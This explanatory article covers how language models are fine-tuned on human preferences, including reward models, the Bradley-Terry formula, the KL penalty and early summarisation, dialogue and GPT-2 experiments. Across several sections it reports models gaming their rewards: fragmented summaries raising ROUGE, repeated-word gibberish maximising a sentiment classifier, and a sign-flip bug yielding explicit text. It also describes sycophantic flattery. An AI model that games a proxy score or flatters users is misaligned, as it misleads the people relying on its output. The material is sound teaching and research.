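# Fine-tuning language models on human preferences: control, measurement and the gap to what users want

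## What does fine-tuning a language model on human preferences involve?

Fine-tuning on human preferences further trains a language model that has already learned to predict text. People compare the model's answers to the same request. A second network learns to predict which answers they choose, and the language model then learns to produce answers that this network scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the approach to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to text in 2019 and to general instructions in 2022. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it has since become the predominant method for aligning large language models, which means getting them to behave as people want.

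### What a base model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the passage is complete. A base model is a language model trained only on this prediction task, using a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. It does not distinguish an answer from any other text that might plausibly follow a question.

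OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledged that GPT-3, which the company released in 2020, learned to predict the next word and not to do the task a user has in mind. OpenAI illustrated the difference with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." Instead of explaining it, GPT-3 continued with similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt could easily be a line in a list of writing exercises, where another exercise would follow. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios for *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at the pattern of a random webpage. InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

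GPT-3 could often do such tasks if the user included worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI described fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that the base model already had, because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. OpenAI inferred this from these amounts rather than by measuring abilities, but it fits the Moon example. A model that can list science topics for children can presumably produce a short explanation too, and fine-tuning makes the explanation the more likely continuation.

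### The parts, in order

The process starts with a prompt, which is the text that a user or a stand-in for the user types. The model produces several answers to it by sampling, which means choosing each token partly by chance, so the answers can differ. Suppose a prompt about the Moon yields one answer in short, plain words and another that digresses into orbital mechanics.

A labeller then reads both answers and picks the better one. Labellers are paid to judge model outputs, and usually didn't write the prompt themselves. A preference label records that, for this prompt, this person chose answer A over answer B. Some studies have labellers compare more than two answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for the best of four, so that labellers could judge more answers for each prompt they read. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues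 (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, had labellers rank between four and nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

People cannot judge every answer the model produces in training, so a reward model scores the answers instead. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled answers but had only 5,000 to 60,000 human judgements in their main experiments. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. It is trained on preference labels so that its scores fit the choices people made. Researchers usually build it from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer with one that outputs the score, so it starts with what that model had already learned about language.

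The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. It samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Most early work used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. The whole process, from labels to reward model to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

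The reference model, which also stays frozen throughout, is a copy of the language model from before preference training. Researchers use it to keep the policy from straying too far, because a reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble those people have judged. Training can push the policy past the point where higher scores still mean better answers, which researchers call overoptimisation. The reference model need not be the base model. Ouyang and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 that had already learned to imitate answers written by their labellers.

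### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

People find it hard to give scores consistently, though a score out of ten would seem to carry more information than a choice between two options. Christiano and colleagues gave this difficulty as their main reason for using comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had the same problem with text in early experiments, where people struggled to make fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Labellers can choose between two answers on the same screen without using a scale, so it doesn't matter if one labeller's 7 is another's 5 or if a labeller's scale drifts over an afternoon.

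*QuRating* (2024), a paper on selecting training text, cites studies in psychology and education, going back to 1927, which also suggest that comparing items in pairs makes people more consistent with themselves and with one another. The paper also reports a small test, covering only 45 pairs, in which the language model GPT-3.5-turbo ordered documents by writing style. The model's order matched human judgement better when it compared pairs than when it gave each document a mark from 1 to 10 (a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match).

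Comparisons are still noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The labellers who judged pairs for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

People's stated preferences also depend on how they are asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared marks from 1 to 7 with choices between pairs of the same answers. The two methods disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases where two answers got the same mark but someone preferred one of them in the direct comparison. The disputed pairs also tended to be close in quality. Even so, the differences were not all noise. In some cases annotators gave the higher mark to the answer denser with information, but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two side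 by side.

### From choices to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model must turn choices into numbers, and most RLHF work does so with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a labeller choosing A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

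The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance of winning. A reward gap of 1 equals about 174 points on the usual Elo scale.

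Training uses the formula to infer scores from the labellers' choices. For each preference label, the reward model computes the probability of the labeller's actual choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model scored the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, the penalty is 0.31. If it scored the chosen answer 1 point lower, the penalty is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over thousands of labels, so that the gaps between scores fit the choices as well as they can. The predictions depend only on these gaps, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt would not change them, and a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself.

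The formula also assumes that labellers make mistakes mainly when the two options are close in quality, but people can click the wrong button even when one option is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

A deeper objection is that a large gap under Bradley-Terry means nearly everyone would choose A, not that A is much better. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give two example pairs of answers. In one, the worse answer has an obvious spelling error; in the other, it contains dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone picks the better answer in both, so the formula assigns the two improvements the same value. They prove that no algorithm working from choices alone can be guaranteed to find the model its developer would most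 prefer, because the data do not show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

The proposed remedy is to ask labellers how much they would pay for the improvement. Five labellers did this for more than 25,000 pairs, and reported that it took them roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing. A model trained on their prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices. This test favours the model trained on prices, because prices are what it learned to predict, but the result does show that the prices were more than noise. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF gets such trade-offs badly wrong.

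### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Keeping the policy near the reference model requires a measure of distance. The usual one is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). In words: take the answers that the policy now gives, ask of each how much more probable it is under the policy than under the reference model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With π for the policy, ρ for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for an answer:

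KL(π, ρ) = average of ln( π(y given x) / ρ(y given x) ), over answers y sampled from π

Suppose the Moon prompt has only two possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. If preference training moves the policy to 90% for the plain answer and 10% for the other, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A policy identical to the reference model has a divergence of zero. Real answers contain many tokens, and small shifts at each token add up, so the divergences in experiments are larger. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one test with continuations of only 24 tokens. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. The divergence measures only how much the policy has changed, so a policy whose answers have improved can have the same divergence as one whose answers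 have got worse.

### Control by the developer and control by the user

Controllability is how reliably a model's behaviour changes in the way someone specifies, and papers differ on who specifies the change. A developer can choose a target before training, collect labels that favour it and change the model for all users. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they trained a model to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. The natural test is to have judges compare the new model's outputs with the old model's on a set of prompts. The new model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judges prefer its output.

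Users have no access to a model's training, so control in use means that the same finished model behaves differently when they ask for something different, either in the prompt or through a setting. This can be tested by varying the request and checking whether the output follows. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "controllability" for this, and uses "alignment" for training towards one preference that stays fixed in use. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a model trained to be cheerful could win nearly every comparison on tone and still fail to write a sombre funeral notice when a user asks for one.

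The early papers were mostly about developers' control over the model. InstructGPT involves both developers' and users' control, because OpenAI trained it to follow users' instructions. Ouyang and colleagues called it easier to control than GPT-3, partly because it more often kept to explicit limits in the prompt, such as a maximum of two paragraphs.

### What people say, what they do and what they are after

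A tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She sees two drafts, is asked which she prefers, and picks the long, courteous one. This is her stated preference, which is what a person reports when asked, whether by a choice, a rating or a description. A minute later she copies the short draft and sends it because it fits in a text message. This is her observed behaviour. Her intent is to have a working boiler by Friday, when her mother comes to stay. Neither draft mentions the date because she never typed it.

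Training on her click would make a model favour long letters, while training on what she sent would make it favour short ones. Neither record contains the deadline, and the most useful reply might have been to ask whether there was one. Stated preference and intent can also differ in more harmful ways, as when a user picks the answer that praises a bad plan. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

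Standard RLHF learns from stated preferences, mostly those of labellers rather than users. Labellers can judge what a user wants only from the prompt, so Ouyang and colleagues told theirs to infer as best they could what each prompt's writer intended, and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They wanted the model to follow explicit instructions and also respect implicit intentions, such as staying truthful. They acknowledged that a labeller's reading could differ from what the user meant, and described the model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

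A win rate has the same limit, because it also counts stated preferences. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers that had trained it. A good result shows that the training fitted those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements captured what anyone really cared about.

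## How did the first systems learn from human judgements of text?

Before 2019, researchers who trained text generators by reinforcement learning usually rewarded them with scores that a computer could calculate, commonly BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both measure how many words and short phrases an output shares with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. These scores take very little computation, so they can be calculated millions of times during training.

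### Higher scores, worse summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The model first learned to predict human-written summaries word by word, and was then trained with reinforcement learning to raise its ROUGE-L score. For each article, it wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other and less probable if it scored lower.

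Reinforcement learning raised the ROUGE-1 score from 38.30 to 41.16. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model wrote them. Average readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18, and relevance from 7.14 to 6.32. Many summaries broke into fragments towards the end, but ROUGE counts shared words whether or not they form sentences. One summary of an article about a Formula 1 race ended with fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And", yet scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the summary from before reinforcement learning.

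*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared such scores with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 articles. The correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.32 for the various versions of BLEU and ROUGE, where 1 would be a perfect match. More than half of the summaries with good scores did not have good human ratings. ROUGE can still rank whole systems reliably because it is averaged over many articles, but reinforcement learning rewards one summary at a time, so it doesn't benefit from averaging.

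Paulus and colleagues fixed the readability problem by training on ROUGE and the original prediction task together. ROUGE-1 ended at 39.87, lower than when training on ROUGE alone, but readability rose to 7.04 and relevance to 7.45, both higher than before reinforcement learning. The prediction task kept the model's sentences similar to those people write, which limited the damage a poor reward could do.

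### Keeping the model close to where it started

The KL penalty used in RLHF does a similar job, and an early version comes from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, much as a base model predicts the next token. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to passages that repeated the same note excessively. The researchers then wrote a reward without using human judgements, basing it on rules of music theory such as staying in key, repeating motifs and not repeating single notes too often.

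They knew that the rules were an incomplete account of good music. So they kept a frozen copy of the original network, which played the part of the reference model, and trained another copy to maximise:

average reward / c − KL(π, ρ)

Here π is the network in training, ρ is the frozen copy and c is a constant. Multiplying the expression by c gives the reward minus c times the KL divergence, so a larger c keeps the network closer to the original. The idea came from control theory, where engineers had already penalised a controller for departing from a default behaviour. Jaques and colleagues trained the network with variants of Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each possible next note will bring.

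Excessive repetition almost disappeared. A network trained on the rules alone, without the frozen copy, lost most of what it had learned from real songs. Under the frozen copy, that network's notes had a typical probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 options would produce. Listeners significantly preferred the tuned melodies to those of the original network. They did not hear any melodies from the network trained on the rules alone, so the listening test doesn't measure how much the penalty contributed.

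A further experiment, on strings of characters that represent molecules, showed that a KL penalty does little to stop a network from exploiting a reward with outputs that the original network already considers likely. The reward favoured valid molecules with some properties of good drugs. The researchers noticed that the network could exploit it by repeating a single "N" or producing long chains of carbon, and they added rules against both. After training, the share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The network had drifted towards simple molecules with a lot of carbon, which scored well on the other criteria and which the original network also considered likely.

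### Learning the reward from people's judgements

Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-written rewards with a reward model. People watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one in three to five seconds. The agent trained on the current reward model while the reward model continued to learn from new comparisons. The researchers used trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO, for the robots and advantage actor-critic, a related algorithm, for the Atari games.

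Agents trained with 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well on the simulated robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, because people gave credit for getting closer to other cars even when the agent failed to pass them. In Qbert, the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but the researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves.

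The reward model needed new comparisons throughout the agent's training. In tests with simulated feedback, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played the same volley endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered in the game from the early clips.

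Researchers collecting human judgements of text had to decide what to ask people. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 people rate 800 translated sentences from 1 to 5 and 14 people compare the same translations in pairs. Comparisons had no clear advantage over ratings. On a measure of agreement between people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, comparisons scored 0.24 and ratings 0.23. Agreement on ratings rose to 0.28 after the researchers adjusted for how harshly each person marked and how widely their marks varied. People agreed with their own earlier answers somewhat more often when comparing, but with so few participants the difference could have been due to chance.

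Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used it to improve a German-to-English translator on TED talks. The BLEU score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. These gains are weaker evidence for human feedback than they seem, because nobody judged the final translations and BLEU is the kind of score that had misled researchers before. The reward model also learned mostly from BLEU-derived scores. To stop it memorising 800 examples, the researchers added 90,000 translations scored this way, and about four in five training batches came from those. When they replaced the human ratings with BLEU-derived scores as well, the translator scored 28.2, practically the same as with human ratings.

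Kreutzer and colleagues also describe an earlier failure with real users, in which an e-commerce company's translation system learned nothing useful from 148,000 star ratings that users gave to translated product titles. The same methods worked in simulations with clean scores, so they blamed the unreliability of the users' ratings.

The evidence was better for summaries. Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2,500 rated summaries. It needs only the article and the summary, without a reference summary. People rated summaries from systems trained on this reward more highly than those from systems trained on ROUGE or by imitation alone. Unlike Kreutzer and colleagues, Böhm and colleagues got better results when the reward model learned which of two summaries was better than when it learned to predict ratings. But they derived the pairs from ratings averaged over five people, so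 this result supports training on pairs, not necessarily asking people to compare summaries.

Yi, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators*, collected judgements on a much larger scale. Annotators read about 160,000 turns from conversations in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition for chatbots. They answered yes or no to whether each reply made sense, stayed on topic and was interesting, and whether they would want to continue the conversation. The researchers trained networks to predict these answers, then used the predictions to choose among 15 candidate replies and to add a term to the chatbot's training objective. Each method improved the replies in human evaluation, and combining them worked best.

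The predictions were uneven, though. The network's predictions of whether a reply was interesting were 83% accurate, but annotators had answered no for 84% of replies, so always guessing no would have been slightly more accurate. Yi and colleagues also trained the system to favour replies with higher BLEU scores when choosing among candidates, so word overlap still had some influence on the result.

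Explicit judgements like these are easy to learn from because people say directly what they think of an output, but they usually don't say why. Another limitation of the Alexa study is that annotators said whether they wanted to continue other people's conversations, rather than their own.

### Learning from users' reactions

Users' responses can also show what they prefer. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, argued that asking people to press buttons would not scale. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and calculated rewards from the conversations afterwards. Most of the rewards depended on the user: positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed, and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". Another rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.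 They then trained new chatbots on the stored exchanges by Q-learning, with and without a KL penalty against a pretrained chatbot.

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, its sentences were more normal, and it became polite and cheerful. Crowd workers rated the quality of the versions with the penalty between 2.3 and 2.6 out of 7, and that of a version without it 1.9. The pretrained chatbot from before this training is a fairer baseline. The new chatbots drew more positive reactions from users than it did, but people did not rate their quality any higher.

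Users' reactions can be misleading. In one published conversation, the chatbot without the penalty produced near-nonsense about how good the user was, and the user replied, "thanks, i appreciate that." A sentiment score would count this as success, although the user may only have been polite. Conversation length is ambiguous too, since people may keep typing because they enjoy the chat or because they still haven't got an answer.

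Jaques and colleagues also trained chatbots on one signal at a time. The chatbot trained on sentiment received the highest quality rating, 2.47. The one trained on explicit upvotes and downvotes received 2.14, which the researchers attributed to how rarely users voted. The margins of error overlap, so this ranking is tentative. Companies with far more users have since trained models on thumbs-up signals. Still, users' reactions provide information during real use without requiring extra effort from them.

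### Asking what the chatbot should have said

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues described a chatbot that used people's reactions to decide when to ask for help. A classifier estimated from the user's latest message whether they were satisfied. If so, the chatbot learned to imitate that message as an example of good conversation. If not, it apologised, asked, "What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the user's answer. This was supervised learning, with no reward to maximise.

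In a sample of 200 answers, 53% could have served as replies word for word, and about a quarter contained a suggested reply inside a longer sentence. Others gave instructions, such as "answer the question about having children!", or listed several options. Such instructions would make no sense as replies to users, so Hancock and colleagues trained one network on two separate tasks, replying and predicting corrections.

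The test was whether the chatbot could pick out, from 20 candidates, the reply a person had actually given. When the chatbot started with 20,000 examples of people talking to each other, adding 60,000 user messages to imitate and 60,000 corrections raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000 examples, the same additions raised its accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. About 20,000 corrections helped as much as 60,000 imitated messages, probably because each correction dealt with a mistake the chatbot had made. The test didn't measure whether users liked talking to the chatbot more.

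The researchers also tried training the chatbot on its own replies, keeping only those that the classifier rated as satisfying the user. Accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%, which suggests that a reply a user seems happy with may still be a poor training example.

A correction can add something that was missing from every answer on offer. The tenant with the broken boiler, for example, could have said that her letter needed to mention Friday. But users who are pleased with a wrong answer won't correct it, because they haven't noticed the mistake. The chatbot also asked for a correction only when its classifier detected dissatisfaction, and the version in the main experiments missed about one case in six.

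### The systems compared

The results below use different measures, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Work | Feedback signal | Quantity optimised | Training method | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Overlap with a reference summary | ROUGE-L | Reinforcement learning | ROUGE-1 up from 38.30 to 41.16; readability down from 6.76 to 4.18 |
| Jaques and colleagues, melodies | Hand-written music rules | Rule score minus KL penalty | Q-learning variants | Listeners preferred the tuned melodies |
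| Christiano and colleagues | Choices between short clips | Learned reward | Reinforcement learning, with new comparisons throughout | Close to training on the true reward for robots; mixed on Atari |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Ratings or comparisons of 800 translations | Learned reward | Reinforcement learning | BLEU up from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings |
| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | Sentiment, length, laughter and similar signals | Combined signals minus KL penalty | Q-learning on stored conversations | More positive reactions, but no gain in rated quality over the pretrained chatbot |
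| Hancock and colleagues | Corrections and satisfied users' messages | Accuracy in predicting users' messages | Supervised learning | Accuracy up from 30.3% to 39.7% with 20,000 initial examples |
| Yi and colleagues | Yes/no answers about chatbot replies | Prediction of replies, plus predicted answers | Supervised training and choosing among candidates | Better replies in human evaluation |
| Böhm and colleagues | Ratings of 2,500 summaries | Learned reward | Reinforcement learning | Higher human ratings than training on ROUGE |

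In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues put the reward model and the KL penalty together, and applied them to a base model.

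## What does the 2019 method optimise?

Ziegler and colleagues started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI base model. In their simplest tasks, the model read 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24 in a happy or vividly descriptive style.

For these tasks they first trained GPT-2 to predict text from BookCorpus, a collection of books. They also set the sampling temperature to 0.7, which makes probable tokens even more probable, so the text is more sensible but less varied. The resulting model was the reference model, ρ, and the policy, π, started as a copy of it.

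### Fitting a reward to choices among four

The reference model wrote four continuations of the same passage, and a labeller picked the best. For the happy style, the instructions were to choose the most positive and happy one. The reward model gives each continuation a reward r, and a formula called the softmax turns the four rewards into predicted choices:

P(b chosen) = exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2)) + exp(r(3)) + exp(r(4)))

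With two options instead of four, this formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. If all four rewards are equal, each continuation has a 25% chance of being the labeller's choice. If one continuation's reward is 1 higher than each of the other three, its chance is 48%, and if it is 2 higher, its chance is 71%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The paper gives the loss as the average logarithm of the chosen option's probability. Training reduces a loss but needs to increase this quantity, so the formula should have a minus sign in front. With that correction, the loss is 1.39 when all four continuations have equal rewards and 0.74 when the chosen continuation's reward is 1 higher than each of the others.

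Under the softmax, the odds between two continuations don't depend on which others are shown. Labellers' choices can break this assumption when several options are alike. Suppose the heroine smiles in three continuations and wins a prize in the fourth. Labellers who like smiles will split their choices three ways, so each smile looks less popular than it would against the prize alone. Ziegler and colleagues note that similar outputs played a large part in their training data, though they didn't measure this effect.

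The reward model, which also started as a copy of the reference model, was trained for only one pass over the labels, because a network of this size can memorise a small dataset. The researchers tried making the reward model and the policy share one network, hoping each would help the other, but never got it to work. The policy had far more text to train on than the reward model had labels, and a shared network that performed well on the policy's task overfitted the labels.

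Labellers' choices determine only the gaps between rewards, so the researchers still had to fix a scale. They shifted and rescaled the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's original code, describes the arithmetic. If the raw rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, the code multiplies each by 0.5 and subtracts 1.5. A raw reward of 7 then becomes 2, which is two standard deviations above the reference model's average. Rescaling changes the gaps, so they no longer translate directly into the probability of a labeller's choice, but it gives a KL penalty of a given strength roughly the same effect from one reward model to the next.

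### Training the policy

The policy doesn't train on r alone. Its reward for writing continuation y after passage x is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln( π(y given x) / ρ(y given x) )

The number β sets how strongly R penalises departures from the reference model. Suppose a continuation has a reward of 2 and the policy makes it ten times as probable as the reference model does. The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30, so with β at 0.15 the penalty is 0.35 and R is 1.65. If the policy makes a continuation less probable, R is slightly higher than the reward. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative.

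In each training cycle, the policy writes a batch of 1,024 continuations, the software computes R for each, and PPO adjusts the policy. PPO compares the reward with a running prediction of the reward at that point in the text. It raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to less. Within a batch, it stops encouraging a change once a token's probability has moved by about 20%. This limit is relative to the policy that wrote the batch, which changes every cycle, so PPO alone would let the policy drift a long way in small steps. The KL penalty limits this drift because it always compares the policy with the same frozen model.

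The code applies the penalty to each token and adds the reward model's score only at the last one. Hugging Face gives an example in which the policy continues the word "usually" with ", he would". After one update, the log probabilities of the three tokens differ from the reference model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64, a total of 0.26. If the reward model scores the whole continuation at 0.4 and β is 0.15, R is 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.26, or 0.36. (The post prints the penalty without its minus sign.)

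Later work supports putting the penalty in the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of including it in training, using two formulas for estimating the KL divergence and placing each in either the reward or the loss, the quantity that the software differentiates directly. When the text comes from the current policy, only the 2019 arrangement gives updates that are correct on average. Some later code puts the penalty in the loss. If the plain log ratio goes there, its average effect on the policy is zero, so it only adds noise to training. In tests on mathematics problems this was sometimes unstable, and one of the other arrangements collapsed. The arrangement used in GRPO, a popular successor to PPO, trained stably although its updates are biased. The algebra also applies to rewards learned from people, but the stability results may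 not, because a program checked the answers in these tests.

### What the KL penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty to preserve variety, keep the policy where the reward model is valid, and keep the text coherent and on topic.

The need for variety arises because the goal is to maximise an average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy for that goal alone puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly, a novelist asking for ten happy continuations would get the same one ten times.

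A short identity, which appears in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), separates two effects of the penalty:

−KL(π, ρ) = entropy of π + average of ln ρ(y), over answers y sampled from π

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over answers, so the first term favours variety. The second term favours text to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

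Coherence was part of the task from the start, but the researchers did not ask labellers to judge it. The instructions for the happy style did not mention whether a continuation should make sense or follow from the passage. Labellers also rarely had to reject nonsense, because all four options came from a fairly fluent model. The labels therefore contained little information about coherence, and the researchers relied on ρ to keep the text coherent.

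In one test without the penalty, the reward came from a classifier that judges whether a product review is positive. The policy continued every passage with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score of 8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive.

In a second run, the researchers replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which keeps only the first term of the identity. The output was more varied and scored about as well as before, but it was still gibberish, with strings such as "Love this ride instantly" in different arrangements. So rewarding variety wasn't enough, and the objective also had to keep the text close to ordinary language.

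An accident gave the opposite result, fluent text from a policy trained towards the wrong goal. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought the lowest ratings while staying close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

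### The best possible policy

The objective is simple enough that its optimum has an exact formula. Leaving out the prompt x to save space, training tries to maximise:

J(π) = average of r(y) − β KL(π, ρ), over answers y sampled from π

Now define a new distribution, π*, by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β):

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/ρ(y)) + β ln Z. If this replaces r(y) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving:

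J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

β ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Korbak and colleagues use the objective in this form, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum with Lagrange multipliers, the standard technique for maximising something under a constraint.

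Suppose a passage has only two possible continuations. The neutral one has a reference probability of 0.9 and a reward of 0, and the happy one has a reference probability of 0.1 and a reward of 2. With β at 1, the neutral continuation has a weight of 0.9, because exp(0) is 1, and the happy one has a weight of 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 1.64, gives the happy continuation a probability of 45%. Halving β doubles the exponent to 4, which raises the happy continuation's weight to 5.46 and its probability to 86%.

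| β | Probability of the happy continuation | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| No penalty | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The rows of the table lie on a curve, the reward-KL frontier, which gives the highest average reward possible at each KL divergence. Its slope at any point is β. At β = 1, moving slightly further from the reference model increases the average reward at a rate of 1 per nat, and at β = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 per nat. The gains therefore shrink as the model moves away from the reference. In the table, the first 0.41 nats add 0.70 to the average reward, while the last 0.72 nats add only 0.28. Where to stop on the curve depends on how far the researchers trust the reward, so the mathematics doesn't determine it.

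Nobody can calculate π* in full for real text, because Z is a sum over every possible continuation. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ continuations of 24 tokens. The 2019 method therefore uses reinforcement learning, which moves the policy towards π* by trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later derived DPO by rearranging the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy.

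Korbak and colleagues read π* as Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The reference model is the prior belief about what text to write, and exp(r/β) is the evidence. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without the KL term makes the text degenerate, whereas a method that only minimises a divergence from a target, and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF's success comes from minimising a divergence rather than from maximising reward.

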